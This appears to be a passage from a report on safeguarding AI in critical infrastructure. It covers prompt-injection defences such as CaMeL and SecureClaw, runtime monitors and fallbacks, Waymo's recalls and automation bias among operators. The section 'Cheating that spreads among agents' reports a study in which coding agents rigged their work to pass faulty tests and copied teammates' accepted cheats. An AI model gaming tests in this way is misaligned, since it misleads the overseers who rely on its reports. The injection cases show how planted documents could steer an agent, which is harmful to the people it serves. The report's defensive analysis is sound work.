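No model reliably ignores planted instructions, so some researchers design the surrounding system so that a model that obeys them can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious side effects. They describe six ways to achieve this, and the table applies them to the invented maintenance agent.

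| Design | How it would work at the invented plant | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of searches and never reads the results | It can't summarise or combine what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it opens a bulletin | A bulletin can still change what the work order says |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each bulletin and answers only yes or no to "Is this a recall?" | A bulletin can make its own answer wrong |
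| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads bulletins but has no tools | The second model can return a false part number |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program for the job before any bulletin is read | The program can't handle events it didn't allow for |
| Context minimisation | Software turns the request into a search, then removes the request before the model writes its answer | The answer may miss details of the request |

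CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code designs. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program to carry out the request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the data the program needs from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check the call against a policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people allowed to see it.

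*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that planted text can't add an action to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will then use that answer. Suppose the maintenance agent's program contains the line "if the bulletin recalls this pump, order its removal". A false bulletin can't make the agent delete records, because no step in the program does that, but it can get a healthy pump removed.

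*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) controls an agent's actions at the point of execution. The agent can propose an action but has no means of carrying it out. A policy engine approves the exact request, including who is asking and who or what it affects, and a separate program checks that approval before acting. For example, approval to isolate pump 2 could not be reused later or applied to pump 3. An approved action may still be a bad idea if the policy is too loose.

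### How much protection, and at what price

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how well CaMeL protects systems in which one agent assigns work to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent had its own copy. Most of the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test doesn't show that CaMeL helps newer models as much as the average suggests. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, with or without CaMeL.

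The remaining 0.2% arose even though each agent was secure on its own. One agent treated some text as untrusted data but then copied it into a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and no attack succeeded in the final tests. An owner who connects agents from two suppliers could easily recreate the flaw, even if both products had passed their security tests.

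CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On the industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The two-channel version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had set its plan before seeing the data, and the task turned out to need another step.

Those figures may understate the loss because the researchers had switched off CaMeL's policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with and without the checks on a set of banking tasks. Using GPT-5.2 with the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary attempts, compared with 32 without the checks. The 48 attempts were 16 tasks repeated three times, so the estimate is rough, but a second model also completed 18.

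Their own agent did much better, completing 36 of the 48 attempts with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Separating instructions from data can't prevent such attacks, because the user has told the agent to treat the data as instructions. An operator who asks the maintenance agent to "do whatever the bulletin recommends" creates the same problem.

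SecureClaw reduced ordinary task success by less. Ma and Schmid report that success fell from 70.1% to 60.8% on a general set of tasks, while successful attacks fell from 31.5% to 0.64%. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so the figures may not carry over to current models.

For a utility, some lost usefulness is often an acceptable trade-off. If the maintenance agent can't finish a third of its jobs, staff can do them as they did before. The loss is harder to accept if the plant has cut those staff because it expected the agent to do all the work.

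### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Cheating meant writing code just to get past the faulty test.

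Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Once the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if it had marked the cheat as accepted.

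The spread also had limits. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, no agent cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. But Vaid notes that another study found more copying by an earlier Claude model than by GPT-5.5, so this result alone isn't enough for an owner to choose a model.

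The findings apply most directly to agents that write software for a utility, especially if an automatic test decides whether to accept the code. They are much weaker evidence about agents that help run a plant. Every task was a programming problem, about 80% of the agents used a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, if the invented plant's software accepted any inspection report with every box filled in, an agent that lacked a pressure reading might make one up, and other agents might copy the method from the accepted report.

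Owners could fix this by checking the reading against the sensor's own records before accepting the report, much as Vaid advises accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Starting a fresh session for each job is another easy precaution. Owners should also test agents in the teams they will work in, because testing one agent alone would have missed most of this behaviour.

### A review checklist

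A reviewer can use this list before an agent gets access to live systems. The tests are for the hypothetical maintenance agent and should run on a copy of the plant's records.

| Subject | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Who can write text that the agent will read? | Put a harmless instruction in a test bulletin and see whether the agent follows it |
| Permissions | What can the agent do that its normal work doesn't require? | Remove those permissions and rerun a month of past jobs |
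| Irreversible actions | What could staff not undo within an hour? | Try to delete a work order without a second person's approval |
| Logs | Can staff tell what the agent read and did? | Reconstruct one job from the log alone |
| Stopping | Who can stop the agent, and what would it leave unfinished? | Withdraw its access halfway through a job and inspect every record it changed |

More people than expected can usually write text that the assistant reads. Suppliers write the bulletins, contractors add notes to work orders, and anyone can send an email. The list of irreversible actions should include sending information outside the plant, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

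For logging, CISA recommends giving the AI an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. If the maintenance agent deleted a record while working under an engineer's account, the log would attribute the deletion to the engineer, and an investigator might question the wrong person. The log should record each document the agent read and each action it took. The model's own explanation is worth keeping but is weaker evidence because, as Vaid notes, a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour.

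Staff should stop an agent by withdrawing its access to tools, because typing "stop" only adds text to the input, and the model may not act on it. The owner also needs a plan for any job the agent leaves unfinished. If the agent has marked pump 2 as out of service but hasn't yet assigned the standby pump, the next shift needs to know that before water demand rises in the morning.

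## Fixing flaws and limiting the harm they can do

When a system fails a test, its owner can usually repair it in several ways. Retraining the model is one of the weaker options, though often the first that comes to mind, because nobody can be certain how the retrained model will behave in every condition. Removing the model's connection to a dosing pump is a stronger repair because the model then can't set a dose at all.

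Workplace safety specialists use a similar ranking. They prefer removing a dangerous machine to putting a guard on it, and they prefer a guard to a warning sign. The table ranks remedies for AI flaws in the same way, strongest first, with examples from the invented dosing plant.

| Remedy | Example | Main cost | A flaw it can't cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the AI function | Go back to the old controller | The plant loses the model's better chlorine control | Faults in the old controller |
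| Narrow the operating limits | Switch the model off above 10 NTU | The plant has no model in storms, when dosing is hardest | Errors in clear water |
| Change the architecture | Add a pH sensor | New equipment and a full round of tests | A badly chosen target |
| Check the inputs | Reject missing, frozen or impossible readings | Interruptions when a genuine reading looks odd | A plausible reading that is wrong |
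| Add independent protection | Fit an output limiter with its own sensor | More equipment to buy and maintain | Poor doses within the limiter's bounds |
| Retrain the model | Add data from storms | Repeating the tests | A missing input or limit |
| Rely on procedure | Test the water by hand every four hours | Staff time, every day | Anything that happens between tests |

The first two remedies work even when nobody knows why the model goes wrong, so they are the natural choice when time is short, but they need preparation. CISA advises having a way to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and adding the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to existing safety and incident plans. It also recommends listing the components that rely on the AI. At the invented plant, the purchasing software might use the model's planned doses to order chlorine. If an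 operator switched off the model without knowing this, the tank could run dry weeks later.

Fixing the missing pH input requires a new architecture, because retraining can't teach a model to respond to an input it doesn't receive. A new architecture can also limit the model's control over the dose. Suppose the old controller sets a base dose and the model can adjust it by no more than 20%. In clear water with a base dose of 2.0 mg/L, the dose stays between 1.6 and 2.4 mg/L. But in the flood described earlier, the water needs 6.0 mg/L, and the model couldn't go above 2.4 mg/L unless the old controller raised the base dose.

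Input checks are easy to add and catch many ordinary faults. A chlorine reading of −3 is impossible, and one that hasn't changed even in the last decimal place for an hour probably comes from a dead sensor. A sensor that reads 0.9 mg/L too high would pass both checks. Comparing it with a second sensor would expose the error, unless the same dirt or intruder had affected both.

The remedies are ranked by strength, but the order in which an owner can apply them may be quite different. A plant might narrow the model's limits today, fit a limiter next month and retrain the model after the winter.

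### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo restricted its driverless taxis' use of freeways three times in 2026 because the cars kept entering closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers the first two occasions. In April, the company reviewed six events in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo imposed restrictions again.

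Waymo attributed the May events to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and on 16 June began installing new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

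By autumn they were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. (This is probably the closure south of San Francisco mentioned earlier, for which accounts give either 5 or 9 November.)

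California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite the corrective action taken after May. The order stands until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

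On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and the company had completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway events. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, and reports that the freeway recall still had no fix on 30 November.

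Keeping the cars off freeways is a sound response after one failed repair, because it doesn't depend on finding the cause of the fault. It costs Waymo business and makes some trips slower. It also leaves the cars on city streets, where they can still meet closed lanes, though at lower speeds. The timing of the response was weaker. Waymo kept the cars on freeways despite eight incidents in five weeks, and in California the regulator acted first. CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for going back to systems without AI. Under a rule such as "two entries into closed lanes in a month and the cars leave the freeway", Waymo would have withdrawn them in October or soon after.

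Showing that the next repair works will take time. The 11 incidents happened over 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days. By the zero-failure rule, the fleet would need about 11 days without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving, to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 109 days to show a tenfold reduction. Both figures are too low, because incidents cluster when several cars meet the same closure. The California order also covers testing, so Waymo will have to collect its evidence in simulation, on closed courses or in other states.

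Waymo had already restricted how its cars operated because of another fault. On faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA to the company.

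Narrowing where a system operates is much harder when the dangerous condition can appear anywhere. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were on or its stop arm was out. A car can avoid freeways, but a school bus may turn up on almost any street, so Waymo relied on a software repair. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair was adequate in 2,895 vehicles, which doesn't mean it has found fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. The repair clearly didn't end the problem, but a count of incidents without mileage can't show whether it reduced the rate.

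Regulators can also restrict a system without banning it completely. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new powers to limit a company's fleet size or where, how fast or in what weather its vehicles drive. An infrastructure owner could write the same options into its own plans.

### Why retraining can break what worked

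A failed repair leaves the system about as dangerous as before. Retraining can also cause a regression, where the system performs worse in conditions it used to handle well.

An ordinary program stores its rules separately, so a programmer can often change one without changing the rest. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers for many different inputs, so training it to fit new data also changes its outputs for old inputs. Engineers can include the old data in the new training, but that doesn't fully solve the problem, because training reduces the average error and may make a few cases worse while improving many others.

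Adding data can even make rare events count for less. In the invented plant's three years of records, 288 of 315,360 readings (about 0.09%) come from its one severe storm. If the supplier adds two more years without such a storm, the share falls to about 0.05%, so large errors during that storm add less to the retrained model's average error.

A total score can hide regressions. Suppose the old model gives a bad dose in 10 of 200 saved cases, and the retrained model in 8. The retrained model may have corrected 2 errors and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 7 and introduced 5 new ones. Only a case-by-case comparison of the two models will show which happened. If the 5 new errors are in storm cases, the plant should reject the update.

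The best-known measurements of how updates affect performance come from language models. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, on telling prime numbers from composite ones. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as random guessing. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period, so an update can make a model better or worse.

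Newer models have had regressions too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. It later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that it had no specific test for this fault. Developers can prevent some regressions. In 2024, researchers at Apple described a training method that cut newly wrong answers by up to 40% when they updated from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

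None of these models sets a chlorine dose, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a small dosing model. But the cause is the same, and checking for it takes little effort. CISA recommends continually refining models with new plant data to improve their accuracy. That makes sense for a model affected by drift, but every refinement produces a new model, so owners should be selective about which ones they install. CISA also advises maintaining a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore a backup. At the invented plant, the backup should include the previous model and its settings.

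The tests repeated after a fix should depend on what the fix changed. Repeating every test after a small correction wastes weeks, and an owner who expects that delay may put off useful repairs.

| Change at the invented plant | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Every saved case, compared one by one with the old model; the storm and sensor tests; any mathematical proof; a new period of shadow operation |
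| Different make of sensor | Input checks and the model's response to the new sensor's noise and delays |
| New limiter setting | Extreme doses in both directions, then a year of past data to count needless interventions |
| Different fallback | A run on the fallback alone, and the timing of the switch to it |
| Wider operating limits | All tests in the newly permitted conditions |

The fallback row is easy to neglect because the model hasn't changed. But the system has to switch earlier if the fallback is slower, so the old switching point may no longer be safe.

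### What an independent limiter is worth

The invented plant's specification still has no maximum dose. The hazard analysis showed that a single fixed maximum wouldn't work, so the limiter needs bounds that change with the turbidity.

In this example, water uses up 0.8 mg/L of chlorine plus a tenth of its turbidity in NTU. The engineers allow for an error of 0.5 mg/L either way. To keep the residual between 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L, the limiter accepts doses between

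1.5 + 0.1 × turbidity and 4.3 + 0.1 × turbidity.

On a clear day, at 2 NTU, the limiter allows a dose between 1.7 and 4.5 mg/L. In the flood, at 42 NTU, it allows between 5.7 and 8.5 mg/L. The lowest safe dose in the flood is higher than the highest safe dose on a clear day. The model would output no more than 3.6 mg/L in the flood, and the limiter would raise that to 5.7 mg/L, leaving a residual of about 0.7 mg/L instead of none.

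Suppose that one in 10,000 of the model's doses is unsafe. At 105,120 doses a year, that is about 10.5 unsafe doses. If the limiter misses 1% of them, for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's errors, the number that get through is

10.5 × 0.01 = 0.105 a year, or about one in ten years.

Now suppose that the limiter and the model share a turbidity sensor, and that this sensor causes a tenth of the unsafe doses. If it sticks at 2 NTU during the flood, the model sets a dose of 2.0 mg/L and the limiter allows it, because both rely on a reading that indicates clear water. The limiter misses all 1.05 unsafe doses a year caused by the sensor, plus 1% of the other 9.5 (about 0.09). About 1.14 unsafe doses a year now get through, about 11 times as many as before. Making the limiter ten times more accurate would hardly reduce this number, because the shared sensor causes nearly all of these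 doses. A second turbidity sensor would help far more.

Independence also reduces the amount of testing. Under the zero-failure rule, the owner's target of one dangerous dose in ten years required 30 years of clean records. A limiter that stops 99% of unsafe doses lets the model make 100 times as many, or one in 10,512 decisions. The clean record then has to cover three times that number:

3 × 10,512 = 31,536 decisions, or about 110 days.

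With the shared sensor, the limiter lets through 10.9% of unsafe doses, and the plant needs about 3.3 years of clean records.

The 110 days are enough only if the owner shows that the limiter misses no more than 1%, which takes about 300 varied trials without a miss. Engineers can run those quickly with the pump disconnected. The 110 days should also include a winter, because a record from May to August would contain none of the plant's storms. The model in this example would probably fail, though the owner would find that out within a few months. At one unsafe dose in 10,000, it would produce an average of about three in 110 days, with only a 4% chance of producing none.

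A separate sensor doesn't make the limiter independent in every way. If the same engineer worked out the chlorine equation for both the model and the limiter, any mistake in it affects both. Neither would account for the farm runoff described earlier, which makes clear water use up more chlorine than the equation predicts. To catch this, the plant has to test the water after the dose goes in.

### Runtime assurance

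Runtime assurance means monitoring a complex controller while it works and switching to a simple one before the process becomes unsafe. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment without having to prove it was free of faults.

The design has a monitor that measures the state of the process, a trusted controller simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct, and a switching rule that determines at each check whether the complex controller may keep running the process.

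The switching rule depends on the recovery region, the set of conditions from which the trusted controller can still keep the process safe. This region is smaller than the set of safe conditions. For example, a car one metre from a wall at 50 km/h hasn't crashed yet, but no braking system can stop it in time. Simplex therefore leaves the complex controller in charge only if the process will still be in the recovery region at the next check, whatever that controller does in the meantime.

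At the invented plant, suppose that a bad dose can make the residual fall by 0.01 mg/L a minute, and that the fallback needs 30 minutes to stop the fall. The monitor checks every five minutes, and its sensor may read up to 0.3 mg/L too high. To keep the true residual above 0.2 mg/L, the plant has to switch at

0.2 + 0.01 × (5 + 30) + 0.3 = 0.85 mg/L.

If an engineer set the switch at the legal figure of 0.2, it would act far too late, because there could already be no chlorine left.

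Switching at 0.85 mg/L would instead keep sending the plant to the fallback when nothing was wrong, because the model aims for 1.0 and the residual naturally varies. If the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mg/L, about 7% will fall below 0.85, or 19 a day. Staff would lose most of the model's benefit and might well disable the monitor.

Better equipment reduces both problems. With checks every minute and a sensor accurate to 0.1 mg/L, the switching point falls to 0.61 mg/L, and only about 25 of the year's 525,600 readings would cross it by chance. Raising the model's target would also widen the margin above the switching point, but it would use more chlorine and probably create more disinfection byproducts. If neither change is acceptable, the process may be too fast for this fallback, and the owner should give the model less authority.

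Switching back to the model requires a separate rule. If the model takes over as soon as the residual recovers, the cause of the first switch may remain, and control can pass back and forth repeatedly. The hypothetical plant could wait until the residual has been steady for two hours and someone has found the cause.

The F-16 fighter has one of the clearest working examples of an automatic fallback. Since 2014, many of these aircraft have carried a system that predicts the flight path, compares it with a map of the ground and pulls the plane up if a crash is imminent. Its designers ranked avoiding crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. This order makes sense because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and it could then prevent no crashes. The system can wait until the last moment because the F-16 pulls up quickly. A treatment plant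 whose fallback takes half an hour would have to start it much earlier.

Trusted controllers don't have to be new. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Infrastructure owners often have something similar in the equipment that the AI replaced.

The approach suits AI because it doesn't require anyone to understand the complex controller. Sharma and Pursiainen accept fully automated control for tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, as long as safeguards in the system's design keep it safe. They point to a 2024 technical report from the international standards body ISO that covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. Sheh and Stanley's planned guidance may cover robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers",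 which always respond in the same way to the same inputs. The fixed rules that corrected the Tennessee speed-limit controller do part of this job too, although they corrected individual outputs rather than taking over control of the road.

Monitors can also become too complex. CISA suggests that owners can move from fixed thresholds to software that detects increasingly subtle faults as their processes mature. This software may catch problems that a threshold would miss, but if it is itself a learned model, it brings back the uncertainty that the simple monitor was meant to remove. It is safer to add the software while keeping the fixed thresholds as a backstop.

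The fallback may be the hardest part to get right. If the chlorine sensor fails, the invented plant's old controller has to dose by flow alone, which doesn't indicate how dirty the water is. In the flood, it would keep adding 2.0 mg/L of chlorine to water that uses up 5 mg/L. With an operating limit of 20 NTU, the plant would therefore switch from the model to a controller that also can't handle floods. The engineers could give the fallback a turbidity sensor and a short table of doses, or have an operator set the dose by hand whenever turbidity is above the limit.

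A fallback can also be dangerous when many machines use it at once, even if it is safe for one. It is reasonable for a single car to stop when its software can't handle a situation, but when hundreds of Waymos stopped in the San Francisco power cut, they blocked ambulances and fire crews. The invented plant has only one pump, so its owner has a simpler task. Running the old controller for one day a month, in dry weather, would show whether it still works and could reveal a problem such as a seized valve before a flood.

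## Whether operators can catch the remaining errors

Limiters, input checks and fallbacks stop many bad outputs, but some wrong outputs look normal and stay within every bound. Many designs rely on the operator to catch these. The owner needs to measure how often operators miss them, just as with the failure rate of any other safeguard. A requirement that an operator approve every action doesn't show whether the operator would notice a bad one.

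Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish approval, where the system waits for a person's consent, from supervision, where it proceeds unless a person intervenes. A tired operator may approve an action without looking at it or, when supervising, fail to notice that something needs to be stopped.

In either role, the operator of the invented dosing plant needs enough time to act before the water becomes unsafe, and information that doesn't come from the model's own sensor. The operator also needs the skill to dose by hand, the authority to overrule the model without asking a manager, and a workable alternative to the model. The old controller, for example, isn't a workable alternative in a flood. If any of these requirements isn't met, the others may be of little use.

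### When the advice is wrong

People tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, a pattern researchers call automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no warning. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

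At Ohio State University, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The score measured how well they told emergencies from other cases, so a fall of more than 100% means they were more worried about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and nurses who saw its predictions got those cases wrong too. Highlighting the relevant patient data had little effect when a prediction was also shown, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical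 settings* (2025).

Experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, but even very experienced people miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

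A course on AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received answers with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free answers.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI improved pathologists' performance overall, and automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy and the general public, and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points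 (9.6 among students).

In all three studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may explain part of the difference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports more direct evidence that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Asking operators for their own judgement first is therefore a simple safeguard, though some alarms leave too little time for it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their real work. The worst figures may therefore overstate the risk for skilled operators at familiar consoles, although the radiologists were also experts.

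Warnings beside the advice can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, with planted errors in half of ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is promising, but the researchers planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. If the models shared a real mistake with ChatGPT, the traffic light might wrongly show green.

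People and AI working together produce some of the best results. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. They usually spotted these, and assessments made with the AI had fewer errors overall. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points in subtle cases of collapsed lung when they had AI support.

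Human review can also make a good system worse. Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human reviewer significantly reduced performance when the AI alone was better than people. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. An operator who rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the 980 good ones prevents 14 mistakes but introduces 49. This is worthwhile if a rejection only leads to a second look, but not if it leaves a working pump out of service.

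### What happened in simulated control rooms

Control rooms have been studied less than hospitals. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, acknowledges that much of its guidance on human performance is based on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. It has turned to simulators to collect better data.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. Each had an hour of training and then dealt with three equipment failures. One group had an AI that suggested what to do. Several people did not immediately notice its suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps. Others stopped using it when its advice seemed to conflict with the written procedure on the same screen.

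In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them dealt only with that alarm. One person who meant to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. Testing the AI by itself would not have revealed any of these problems.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a study of 47 participants, AI decision support improved performance and reduced workload. Its effect on situational awareness, an operator's understanding of what the plant is doing and what will happen next, is less clear. The abstract reports an increase, but the introduction warns of a possible decrease and of over-reliance. Owners should measure awareness separately from performance, because an operator can follow good advice quickly without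 understanding the problem.

Operators have a better chance of catching errors when they have more time to decide. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advice tools in a power-grid control room. It offers several plans for preventing overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. Operators often have time to compare the plans, and they keep full control, so they can reject all of them.

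### Alarms that are usually false

An operator deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are right. Suppose that one machine-day in 1,000 precedes a failure. A detector catches 95% of those days and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Over 100,000 machine-days, it raises

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms and 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false ones.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (8.7%) are correct. An operator who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 91% of the time, so operators could easily fall into that habit.

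Catching every failure would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9.1%. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect on that share, but it would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the alarms to be correct.

A second, independent check helps a great deal. CISA suggests training staff to compare AI outputs with other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear. If a manual check were as accurate as the detector and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, about 90% of the alarms it confirmed would be right. The two together would catch about 90% of failures, compared with 95% for the detector alone.

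Staff also need to know what to look for. Sloley, in *Is AI Actually Ready for Process Troubleshooting?*, advises checking whether the diagnosed fault would explain every symptom they can see, and whether its other expected effects are present. For instance, if the AI blames a badly worn bearing, the bearing will probably be hot, which a technician can check in a minute.

### When approvals pile up

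An approval system can also fail because requests arrive faster than people can read them. Twenty people who take 30 seconds over each request can clear 40 a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits

600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

The delay lasts well beyond the rush. If arrivals then drop to 30 a minute, the team reduces the queue by only 10 a minute and needs another hour to clear it. Waymo had this kind of backlog during the San Francisco power cut.

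The team could keep up by spending 20 seconds on each request instead of 30, but it would then check least carefully during an emergency. Ten more trained people would also be enough, if the owner could get them to their desks in time. Reducing the number of requests is usually better. The team can make one decision for many requests with the same cause, and the system can take easily reversed actions within limits without approval.

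The owner must also decide what happens when nobody answers. Automatic approval removes the safeguard when the team is busiest, but automatic refusal may stop the service. The right choice depends on how fast the process changes. At the invented plant, a bad dose can lower the residual by 0.01 mg/L a minute, so a 15-minute wait could lower it by 0.15 mg/L. The plant can tolerate that drop if it starts at 1.0 mg/L, but a grid operator with a badly overloaded line may not have 15 minutes.

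### Taking over and staying in practice

As automation improves, people get less practice at working without it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis which found that as machines took on more of the work, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

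Takeover times also vary widely. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. A design that allows only the average time would give too little time to anyone slower than that, so an owner should plan for the slowest takeover that is reasonably likely.

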